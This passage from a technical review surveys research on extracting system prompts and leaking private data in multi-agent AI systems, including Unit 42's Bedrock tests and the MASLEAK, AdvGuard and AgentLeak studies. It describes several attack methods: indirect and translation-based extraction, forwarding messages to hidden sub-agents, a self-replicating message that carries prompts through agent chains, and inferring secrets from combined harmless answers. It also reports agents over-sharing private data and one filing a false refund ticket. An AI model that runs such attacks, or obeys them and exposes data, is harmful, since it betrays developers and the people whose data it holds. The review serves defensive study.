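Evidence from deployed applications also suggests that such instructions are weak. Yang and colleagues sent known extraction questions to 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts. The researchers counted a leak only if the developer confirmed it, or if the same content came back in at least seven of ten attempts and two reviewers agreed. About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure. The instruction therefore often fails, but its success rate is unknown because nobody could check the hidden prompts of the applications that leaked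 nothing.

Confidentiality instructions can work much better when nobody is trying to extract the information. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to agree on who would do which task, and they knew of a private wish not to be paired with a colleague called Bob. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents mentioned it. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strong one to 1%. But the agents also became more deceptive, and even under the strong instruction, 16% revealed that an employee was unprepared for a task, a private fact they treated as appropriate to share. A clear instruction may therefore work well for an orchestrator that shares too much, but a sub-agent under persistent questioning needs other protection.

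One option is to examine the questions as a series. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a filter that links similar questions within a session and looks for patterns typical of extraction. It caught all the attacks in multi-turn tests and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless traffic. When placed in front of models under attack by two adaptive methods, it reduced exact leaks to 1% or less.

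AdvGuard depends on every question passing through it and being matched to the correct session. To protect a sub-agent, it would have to check delegation messages as well as the user's messages. It does not cover an attacker who spreads the questions over separate sessions, and spreading them over several agents could cause the same problem.

Yang and colleagues propose strengthening the instruction itself by adding a short sequence of trained numbers after it, which keeps the model's attention on the prohibition. In their tests, this matched the protection of the best existing defences and left the applications over 33% more usable. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a platform operator could use it, but a developer who rents a model through an ordinary API could not.

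### Tests on newer models

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini ran the closest later test, with a catalogue they fixed in October 2026. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with an order never to reveal it in any form. A cheap AI agent, directed by a researcher, then tried to get the code. Only an exact copy counted as a success, so the results do not depend on a similarity score.

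The agent obtained the code from 296 of 363 models. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, and the remaining 50 did not reveal it. Asking for a French translation of the instructions worked on 116 models, but the agent tried this technique first, so the high count does not show that it was the most effective.

Models that revealed the code include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both from the JustAsk study, and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The newest models from the largest American companies (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, the GPT-6 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7) all kept the code. In one late stage, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations with the difficult models and got one further code.

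The trend has exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.4 did, as did Mistral Large 4, which was released after the researchers had finalized their list. Developers who use cheaper models for sub-agents cannot assume that these are as resistant as the best model from the same company.

Serpa and colleagues stress that a model which kept the code may still fail against a technique they did not try. Their test also does not measure whether a model reveals the gist of its prompt, which is mostly what JustAsk obtained. The agent approached each model as an ordinary user, so the test does not show whether a sub-agent on one of the newest models would resist its own orchestrator equally well.

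### Whether system prompts should count as secrets

The best-known of these prompts are already public. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analysed the prompts of three coding agents using only public material. He took Claude Code's from its downloadable software package, Codex CLI's from a text file in its open-source repository, and Gemini CLI's from the code that assembles it. xAI has also published Grok's prompt. Extraction adds little in these cases, and Zheng and colleagues could validate their results only because public copies existed.

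Publishing a prompt can also improve it, because outsiders can report faults only if they can read the text. Mason found four direct contradictions in Claude Code's prompt, where one section required the agent to use its to-do list tool constantly and others prohibited this while saving or submitting code.

However, many prompts contain more than general rules. Of the leaking applications Yang and colleagues examined, 4.7% exposed private documents or similar material from the application's knowledge base, 2.9% exposed a developer's personal details, and 1.6% exposed credentials such as keys. One popular travel planner's prompt contained its key for a map service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

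Rules can be sensitive too, especially their exceptions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers dangerous questions in detail once the user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who knows this will claim to be a teacher. Hiding the exception delays such an attacker, but the rule is still weak because anyone can satisfy it with a false claim.

The most sensible policy is to write system prompts as if they were public. Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for software, as saying that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Prompts should therefore contain no keys or customer records, and the harness has to enforce any rule that must hold even after an attacker has read the prompt.

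This is harder to follow when a sub-agent needs the information for its work. In the release task, the company can keep the description of the flaw out of the code editor's system prompt, but the orchestrator then has to put it in the delegation message. The system prompt and the message end up in the same context, so the same indirect questions can draw out either. The company therefore also has to control who can question the code editor. In Claude Code, a web researcher that has read a planted instruction could use its messaging tool to send the code editor such questions. Leaving that tool off the web researcher's tool list prevents it from asking directly.

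## Piecing together secrets from several agents' answers

An outsider can often reach the sub-agents of a multi-agent product through the orchestrator, which passes on much of what users write. Developers may still think of the sub-agents as hidden, because users normally talk only to the orchestrator and see only the final answer. An outsider can also combine harmless answers from several agents to work out a secret that none of them revealed.

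### Reaching hidden agents in Amazon Bedrock

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*. It describes test attacks on a demonstration application that advises on energy use and was built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. The application's orchestrator, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls a supervisor, has three sub-agents, one each for forecasting consumption, advising on solar panels and reducing peak load. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat window. The application used Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default prompts, and Unit 42 left Bedrock's optional protections off.

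Bedrock has two modes. In supervisor mode, every request goes to the supervisor. In routing mode, a router sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent and only complicated ones to the supervisor. An attacker has to know the mode to get a message to a particular sub-agent. The router's default prompt contains a tag that the supervisor's lacks, and the supervisor has a tool for sending messages. Unit 42 used these differences to write a request that produced a different reply in each mode.

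The next step was to find the sub-agents. The supervisor's default prompt tells it not to disclose its tools or the names of other agents. Like JustAsk, Unit 42 asked for the protected information indirectly. It requested a thorough description of what each sub-agent could do, supposedly so that a virtual assistant could submit suitable tasks. The supervisor gave no exact names, but its descriptions made each sub-agent's purpose clear. The attacker could then refer to a sub-agent by its job and tell the supervisor to forward a message to it unchanged.

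The solar panel agent paraphrased its instructions, including its role and operating rules. The peak load agent, which Unit 42 reached in routing mode, listed its tools with their purposes, inputs and outputs. Unit 42 also got the solar panel agent to misuse its support ticket tool, which is meant only for panel problems the agent cannot solve itself. The agent filed a false ticket for a refund and free credits, and the tool's log contained the attacker's text.

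Bedrock's prompt-attack guardrail, a filter that works independently of the agents' prompts, stopped all of these attacks. Unit 42 does not report trying to reword the messages to get past the guardrail, so this result applies only to the attacks it had already written. It also recommends the default pre-processing step, which classifies a request before the supervisor acts on it. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

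A developer could easily have been unsure whether pre-processing was on, because AWS's *PromptConfiguration* lists the step as disabled by default, while *Configure advanced prompts* lists it as enabled. According to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS closed Bedrock Agents Classic to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing applications still run. The recommended successor, AgentCore, can enforce guardrails but has no direct equivalent of the pre-processing step, so developers who relied on it have to rebuild it when they move.

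### How MASLEAK carries prompts through a chain of agents

Unit 42 questioned one sub-agent at a time and could read each reply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a more difficult case, in which the outsider writes to the first agent in a system and sees only what the last one produces. If an agent in the middle discloses its prompt, the outsider learns nothing unless every later agent passes the disclosure on. Their attack, MASLEAK, has to succeed at three stages:

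P(extract) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(survive)

The attack works only if the request reaches the agent, the agent reveals its information, and that information reaches the final output. If each stage worked 90% of the time, the whole attack would work about 73% of the time. Earlier methods for extracting prompts were designed only for the second stage, getting the agent to reveal its information.

MASLEAK's message has a part for each stage. One part is a request for the agent's name and its instructions or tools. Another is a form whose first entry contains invented details of an agent from the same field and whose second entry is blank. The last part is an instruction to repeat the whole message in the agent's output. The next agent therefore receives the request and the partly completed form, adds its own entry and passes everything on. Wang and colleagues took the idea from computer worms,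 which copy themselves from one machine to the next.

Because models sometimes invent entries, MASLEAK sends several versions of the message and keeps the content that recurs. It counts the names to find the number of agents. To work out which agents send their output to which others, it uses the order of the entries and asks each agent which agents came before it. The attack typically needs fewer than ten messages.

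Wang and colleagues tested MASLEAK on 810 automatically generated systems for software, finance and medicine. Each had three to six agents, arranged in one of five layouts.

| Model used by the agents | Similarity of system prompts | System prompts recovered in full | Tools identified | Score for number of agents | Score for layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 72% | 57% | 0.986 | 0.904 |
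| GPT-4o mini | 0.728 | 57% | 35% | 0.944 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.775 | 60% | 71% | 0.989 | 0.890 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.723 | 52% | 44% | 0.988 | 0.887 |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions. That figure matches the average similarity score for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models, and is not the share of attacks that worked. The full-recovery column is more informative because it counts a prompt only if the attacker's reconstruction contains its complete text, ignoring punctuation. This avoids the doubts about similarity scores in the JustAsk study. Even by this measure, the attacker recovered more than half of the hidden system prompts.

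The layout made a large difference. With GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues' overall score, an average of seven measures, was about 0.92 for simple chains but 0.70 for trees, where information has to pass through branches. Systems in which all the agents are connected scored 0.89, probably because the message has so many routes through them.

The "real-world" tests covered 20 applications. Ten were published examples for CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, and the researchers ran these on their own machines. PhD students built the other ten for the study and published them on Coze, a commercial platform. The overall score averaged 79.2% for the CrewAI applications and 81.4% for the Coze ones, but individual results ranged from 23% for a screenplay writer to 100% for a financial planner. The Coze results show that the platform did not block the attack, but they are weak evidence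 about established products, whose owners may have added their own defences.

Simple defences helped only a little. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, repeating the agent's task after the user's text reduced full recovery of system prompts from 62% to 46%. A detector that looks for unnatural wording missed 72% of the attacks, and another that checks whether an agent still follows a test instruction missed 82%.

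These results may overstate the danger to current systems, since all four models date from 2024 and the newest models resist direct extraction much better. *WebWeaver* (2026) also points out that a keyword filter can easily stop attacks like MASLEAK that ask agents to identify themselves. Restricting what agents can pass on would be a more basic defence. If the harness accepts only a date or a yes-or-no answer from an agent, that agent cannot pass the form on.

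### Working out the layout

A system's layout can be a trade secret, because finding one that works well takes time and money. An attacker can also use it to identify which agent receives the most information. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports that layouts reconstructed from outside the system scored above 0.89 in every setting, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.926 on Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system.

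An attacker can also work out the layout without asking for names. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CIA, which gets the agents' intermediate reasoning into the final answer and then compares what each agent wrote. If one agent's text depends closely on another's, the two are probably connected.

Their defence, MIRAGE, rewrites the reasoning that outsiders see so that it suggests a false layout, without changing the agents' real connections. They measured how well the attacker could tell real connections from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On systems designed with one common method, the attacker scored 0.70 to 0.81 against ordinary warnings and text separators, and 0.64 to 0.68 against MIRAGE, which is still better than guessing. *Illusion* (2026), a later study,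 notes that MIRAGE assumes the defender can rewrite what the attacker reads, so it doesn't help once the attacker has the original messages.

### When harmless answers add up

In all these attacks, at least one agent discloses something it should have withheld, but an outsider can also learn a secret when every agent follows its rules. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes inference, where someone can deduce a hidden fact from a single answer, from composition, where deducing it requires two or more answers.

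Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call the second case compositional privacy leakage. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker works out a secret *s* as

*s* = *g*(*K*, *H*)

where *K* is what the attacker knew at the start, *H* is the history of questions and answers, and *g* is the attacker's method of combining them. No single agent's data contains *s*, and no single answer reveals it.

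For the release task, suppose the company lets outside contributors question the three sub-agents through a project chat. It has approved one answer from each sub-agent.

| Sub-agent | Permitted answer | Reason for permitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | It looked up how to attach a security notice to a new version | The registry's rules are public |
| Code editor | It last changed the file that unpacks compressed archives | The package's file names are public |
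| Writer of release notes | The next version comes out on Thursday | Users need time to plan the update |

An attacker who knew the file name and the date would know where to look for the flaw and how long there is to exploit it. With the web researcher's answer, a contributor can also conclude that there probably is a flaw. The current version is on the public registry, so *K* includes its source code and the contributor can start searching at once. The conclusion could be wrong, since the security notice and the changed file might concern different problems, but an attacker loses little by checking.

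A rule that examines one answer at a time cannot prevent this, because it ignores what the questioner already knows. It must either allow all three answers to everyone or refuse at least one of them to everyone. The release date is harmless to a user who knows nothing else, but it lets someone who has the other two facts work out the secret. A filter that searches the answers for the registry key or the description of the flaw finds neither. Context isolation makes the problem harder to notice, because the writer does not know what the code editor has told the same person.

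Even very small disclosures can add up. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in any of 64 files. An answer that rules out half of the remaining files provides one bit, so six such answers identify the file. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this kind of measure to chains of agents. It defines the total leak as the mutual information between all the agents' private data and the final output, meaning how much the output reduces an observer's uncertainty about that data. A developer can't determine this total just by limiting each agent's leak separately.

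Sometimes the orchestrator combines the answers, since it receives all the return messages. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests a similar problem in single agents, which are given a harmless task but receive results from several tools that together support a sensitive conclusion. In one background review, Qwen3-32B wrote that a person's records contained a marker relating to custody and a court outcome. GPT-5.4, given the same evidence, reported only that the records and the identity check agreed. Checking the final answer could catch Qwen's mistake, because the conclusion appears in the text. In the release example, the contributor draws the conclusion, so it never appears in any agent's output.

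### Testing agents that guard separate facts

Patil and colleagues created 119 scenarios in which the agents' combined facts were either sensitive or harmless. Each agent held a different table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking them to purchases. In one example, the attacker links a customer called John to a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, then finds no heart condition in his insurance claims. From this, the attacker can infer that John is worried about a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed.

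The attacker was an agent running on Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask for. The test therefore measures whether the agents would reveal the pieces, not whether an attacker could devise the plan. The agents holding the tables ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

Patil and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, an agent reads the questioner's earlier questions before it answers and infers what they are trying to find out. It refuses if the questioner seems to be collecting most or all of a risky combination. They call this a "theory of mind" defence, after the human ability to work out what others know and want.

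In the second defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers, but not their underlying tables, and vote on each new question. A single vote is enough to block it.

In the following table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right result.

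| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of risky combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same list and the past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Inferring the questioner's aim | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
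| Agents voting together | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Inferring the questioner's aim blocked most leaks, but it made the agents suspicious of legitimate users. Compared with reasoning alone, success in the harmless scenarios fell by about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5. Joint voting blocked slightly fewer leaks for all three models, but success in the harmless scenarios was slightly higher than with reasoning alone.

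Adding a record of past questions to the list of risky combinations improved GPT-5's protection from 75.9% to 92.1%, but it improved Gemini's only slightly and made Qwen's worse. Qwen and Gemini, the two weaker defenders, became much more cautious only when the prompt told them to work out what the questions were leading to, or when they voted.

Patil and colleagues conclude that joint voting gives the best balance between protection and usefulness. If the two percentages are averaged, joint voting comes first only for Gemini. For Qwen, one agent voting several times is ahead by 0.3 points, and for GPT-5, the list with past questions is ahead by 0.8. A stricter measure pairs each sensitive scenario with a harmless one and requires the agents to handle both correctly. The best result on this measure was 61.8%, from Gemini with joint voting.

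The test also made the defenders' job easier, because the prompts for both proposed defences named the risky combination and explained that access to only part of it was acceptable. To write such a prompt for the release task, someone at the company would have to realise in advance that the security notice, the changed file and the date are dangerous together. Compositional leaks are hard to prevent largely because people fail to foresee such combinations. The percentages for blocked leaks may also slightly overstate how well the defences work, since they include cases in which the attacker made a mistake.

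### The cost of a shared record

A system can recognise a dangerous combination only if some part of it has a record of what the questioner has already learned. In the release task, a shared record would show the writer that the same contributor had asked about the security notice and the changed file, so the writer could withhold the date.

But such a record brings together the facts that the company wanted to keep apart. With joint voting, the web researcher would receive the code editor's answer about the archive file so that it could vote on the next question. This breaches data minimisation by putting more unneeded data in internal messages. A planted instruction could also make the web researcher send the record out.

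The company can reduce this risk by keeping the record in the harness. The harness could store only the categories of answer a contributor has received, such as "changed file" and "security notice", and refuse a third from the same list. No sub-agent would then see another's answers. This works only for combinations that the company has listed, and someone has to sort each answer into the right category. A model could do this, but it would make mistakes.

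The record also contains information about the people asking, because it has to link each question to a person for as long as combining the answers remains dangerous. Deleting the history every evening would let a contributor avoid detection by asking one question a day. Even a long record fails if the contributor uses three accounts, or if three colleagues each ask one question and share the answers. Linking accounts to prevent this would require more monitoring of ordinary users.

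Joint voting also adds model calls and delay. If three agents vote on every question, ten questions require 30 model calls for the votes, in addition to the calls that produce the answers. The agents can vote at the same time, so each question is delayed only as long as the slowest vote takes, but the company still pays for all three votes. The agents also have to handle questions from the same person one at a time. If a contributor sends all three questions at once and the agents handle them in parallel, each vote may use a record that does not yet include the other two answers. Patil and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker waits for each answer before asking the next question.

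Withholding one fact from everyone has fewer drawbacks when the secret lasts only until Thursday. The company could tell the code editor not to discuss which file it has changed until the new version is out. Contributors would still know that a security update was coming and when to install it, but they would have to wait a few days to learn which part of the package it corrects.

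## Private data in the messages between agents: the AgentLeak benchmark

Private data can spread through a multi-agent system even when nobody asks for it. The orchestrator's model writes each delegation message and may include far more than the sub-agent needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to measure how often this happens, with and without an attacker.

### The scenarios

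AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each contains an office task, invented private records and a list of the fields that the task requires. In one, the agents must schedule a patient's follow-up appointment and check the insurance with the billing department. The median scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task requires 3. Two experts in each domain rated every field, and the permitted list includes only those that both considered definitely or probably required.

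The researchers ran every scenario on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. Each run had two versions, one in which a single agent did the whole task and one in which an orchestrator worked with one sub-agent. Of the 5,000 planned runs, 21 timed out or produced incomplete records, which left 4,979 pairs to compare.

Half of the scenarios have no attacker. In a quarter, the attacker plants text in material that the agents read, such as web pages or documents. In the rest, the attacker controls part of the system, such as a tool or one agent's role.

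### How AgentLeak detects a leak

As before, *V* is the set of private fields and *A* the subset that the task requires. A field *v* in *V* but outside *A* has leaked through a channel *C* if

sim(*v*, content of *C*) > *τ*

Here, sim measures how closely the text in the channel matches the private field in meaning, and *τ* is a threshold that the researchers set at 0.72. If the orchestrator in the release task told the web researcher that the unpacking code has a hole, the message would count as a leak even if it used none of the wording in the description of the flaw.

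The detection software makes three checks. It searches for unique marker strings that the researchers planted in the records, then for known formats such as social security numbers and diagnosis codes. Finally, it uses a small language model to detect paraphrased private facts. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, the marker search alone found 8% of the leaks, the first two checks together found 18%, and all three found 93.4%. All three together also wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless pieces.

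A message with one unnecessary phone number counts the same as one with a complete medical record, so the results show how many runs leaked but not how much each one leaked. A table of definitions in the paper also treats all private data in messages between agents as unauthorised, but the formula permits the fields in *A*. If the software followed the table, some of the reported leaks would be fields that the sub-agent needed.

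### Results for outputs, messages and memory

| Channel | Single agent | Orchestrator and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks of private data in the final output. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that coordination between the agents may explain this, but they acknowledge that the orchestrator's more structured prompt could also be the reason. However, the messages between the agents also leaked private data, so the share of runs with a leak anywhere rose by more than half.

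The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks, but it also raises false alarms, which push the figures up. If its error rates for pieces of text also held for whole runs, the true leak rates would be about 72% for messages and 25% for final outputs, a slightly wider gap than reported.

Messages leaked more often than outputs for every model, but the rates varied widely.

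| Model | Output leaked | Message leaked | Output clean, but messages or memory leaked | Share of leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% | 61% |

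### What a check of the final output misses

An output check would miss about 61% of the AgentLeak runs in which data leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate the problem when they say that output checks miss 41.7% of violations, because they divide the 2,076 missed runs by all 4,979 runs, including those in which nothing leaked.

The share of leaking runs that an output check misses is highest for the models with the cleanest outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in every respect, but 88% of its leaking runs had a clean final answer. A company that chose its model by checking outputs would learn little about what the agents tell each other. The share also varies by domain, from about 72% in healthcare to 46% in corporate work.

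Checking the messages would have found nearly every leaking run in the main test, since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere and 68.8% leaked in a message. But messages are harder to check than outputs. The auditor needs the text of the messages, which OpenAI's interfaces can omit or encrypt. The auditor also has to know what each recipient is allowed to see, because a diagnosis that one sub-agent needs may be unnecessary for the next. Searching for known formats isn't enough, because 184 of the 226 leaks that the researchers classified by type expressed the private fact in other words.

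Even a full audit of the messages would miss what agents send to outside services. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, private data reached tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Logs contained private data even more often, because they recorded the model's reasoning about data it then withheld.

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found the same problem in single agents. They gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, with no attacker, and 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained private data that the tool did not need. In their opening example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer centre when the city would be enough. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

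### The role of attacks

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four frameworks for building agent systems, without an attacker, and found that messages between agents leaked private data in 28% to 35% of cases. The researchers attribute the higher rate in the main test, 68.8%, to the scenarios that included an attack, but their own breakdown of the results contradicts this.

| Scenarios | Output leaked | Message leaked | Memory leaked |
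|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Attacker plants text | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Attacker controls part of the system | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Attacks made almost no difference to leakage, which was slightly lower with the stronger attacker. The framework test used different software and a selected sample of scenarios, either of which could explain its lower rates.

The reported attack success rate of 79.9% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It counts any attacked run in which a private field leaked through any channel, and many of those runs would have leaked without the attack. Most of the over-sharing in AgentLeak is the models' ordinary behaviour, so blocking planted instructions would not remove it.

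### Whether sharing with a trusted sub-agent is a leak

AgentLeak counts a record as leaked even if the orchestrator sent it to a sub-agent working for the same organisation. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that unnecessary sharing may be unlawful even without a breach of confidentiality, though they do not claim that every such leak is free of one. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists data minimisation as a basic principle, and Quebec's Law 25 also limits what organisations may share internally. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that regulators and legal scholars still have to settle how such rules apply to messages between agents.

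This is a good reason for a hospital or a bank to take the figures seriously. It doesn't apply to the release task, because the description of a security flaw is not personal data. In that task, the reason to avoid over-sharing is the risk of a later breach, which depends on what the recipient can do. Giving the description to the web researcher is much riskier than giving it to a sub-agent with no tools and no stored records, but AgentLeak's measure would count the two equally.

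### Why agents share more with each other

A delegation message has to explain a task, and the easiest way is to include everything about it. Models may also protect private data less when their output is addressed to a machine. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models the same records and the same privacy policy, and varied the recipient and the format of the answer.

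In plain text, the models leaked private data in 83.3% of answers to a human user and 94.8% of answers to an AI agent. When they had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the two rates were almost equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%. These rates are high because the requests were designed to draw out private data. With ordinary requests, the models leaked private data in 12% of cases.

A further test suggests that GPT-4o reveals more private data in a technical setting, perhaps regardless of whether the recipient is a machine. The model revealed an average of 4.2 private fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to be reliable. The same controlled test found no significant effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

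Requiring delegation messages to follow a fixed format might therefore reduce over-sharing a little, but it would not change which information the orchestrator's model treats as necessary for the sub-agent.

### Newer models and other frameworks

All five AgentLeak models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to do better. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut et al., 2026) reran the attacked scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Without added protection, 23.1% of runs leaked in at least one of the four channels monitored. In the original attacked scenarios, 66% to 71% of runs leaked, counting only leaks in messages. The comparison is rough because *MAS-Guard* did not cover shared memory and split its scenarios differently between attacked and unattacked.

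Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reused 485 of the scenarios and added agents, for a total of up to ten. They measured how often a private value reached one of the added agents, none of which had permission to see it. Without an attacker, the rate varied with how they connected the agents: 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5 mini, 35% to 50% with Qwen3-32B, 21% to 24% with Llama 3.3 70B, and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5 mini did worse than the older Llama, so a newer model is not always safer.

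The choice of framework made an even larger difference. With Qwen3-32B in every case, the leak rate was 43.4% for AutoGen, 25.5% for LangChain and 21.0% for CrewAI, but below 0.7% for Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit. El Yagoubi and colleagues had found similar results across four frameworks and concluded that the problem affects agent software in general. Two of those four, LangChain and CrewAI, are among the three that leaked most in Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, so the similarity may reflect which four were tested.

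Part of the difference may come from how frameworks carry information forward. In a two-level hierarchy built with AutoGen, private data reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when the agent that held the data could message one directly, and in 2.8% when the message had to pass through another agent. With LangGraph, the rate was 55.9% for direct messages and 60.3% for indirect ones. Ogundoyin and Ikram think this may be because LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state, while AutoGen's agents have to repeat it in each message.

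AgentLeak also tested for secrets that two agents could work out only by combining what they knew, and confirmed none among 172,949 pairs. In these scenarios, the danger was agents simply forwarding private data. The earlier work on combining harmless answers used scenarios built to contain such combinations, so the results do not contradict each other.

The most capable current models still share private data with people who should not have it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents for this on 936 office tasks, but did not check the messages between agents.

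| Model | Software running the agent | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Development Kit | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which leaked least in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test, leaked in 93.7% of these tasks. The five-run figures show that one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will keep the same data private next time.

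Both studies found that agents leak some kinds of data much more often than others. In Guo and colleagues' test, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time on average, but personal preferences 84.7% of the time. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's test, Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but forwarded internal notes in 36.4% of cases. In the release task, a model might therefore protect the registry key, which is easy to recognise as a secret, and still pass on the description of the flaw.

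### Filtering outputs and filtering messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested existing defences on a selection of scenarios without attackers.

| Defence | Final output leaked | Messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 6% | 30% |
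| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 8% | 29% |

The output filter nearly eliminated leaks in the final answer but had no effect on internal ones, because it receives only the final answer. The result for the privacy instruction is more informative, since the instruction could have influenced the internal messages but barely did. The researchers had selected tasks that involve more disclosure, and on these tasks, outputs leaked more often than internal channels when there was no defence. This is the reverse of the main result, so the balance between the channels depends partly on the tasks.

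They then built a filter that masked private fields in internal messages and memory unless the scenario permitted them there. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while output leaks stayed at about 8%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. With only 120 scenarios, the true drop could be from about 1 to 8 percentage points. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, a ban on sharing any private data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%.

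Sharing what a task requires and withholding the rest is also difficult for the models themselves. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between two agents that each held a different person's private information. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. The models that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the inappropriate ones, and leaks rose as much as threefold when the conversation grew from one turn to six.

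AgentLeak gave its filter a complete list of the private fields and the permitted ones, which a company would not normally have. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that had to find the private values itself, check whether the recipient was allowed to see them, and disguise or remove those that were not permitted. The rate of unauthorised disclosure fell from 96.7% to 29.3%, and the filter had failed to detect 95.5% of the remaining disclosures.

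Checking the recipient made little difference to the number of leaks, but it preserved much more of the useful information. A filter that removed every private value it found left 28.3% of unauthorised disclosures in place, almost the same share as the filter that checked the recipient. However, it let through only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the filter that checked the recipient.

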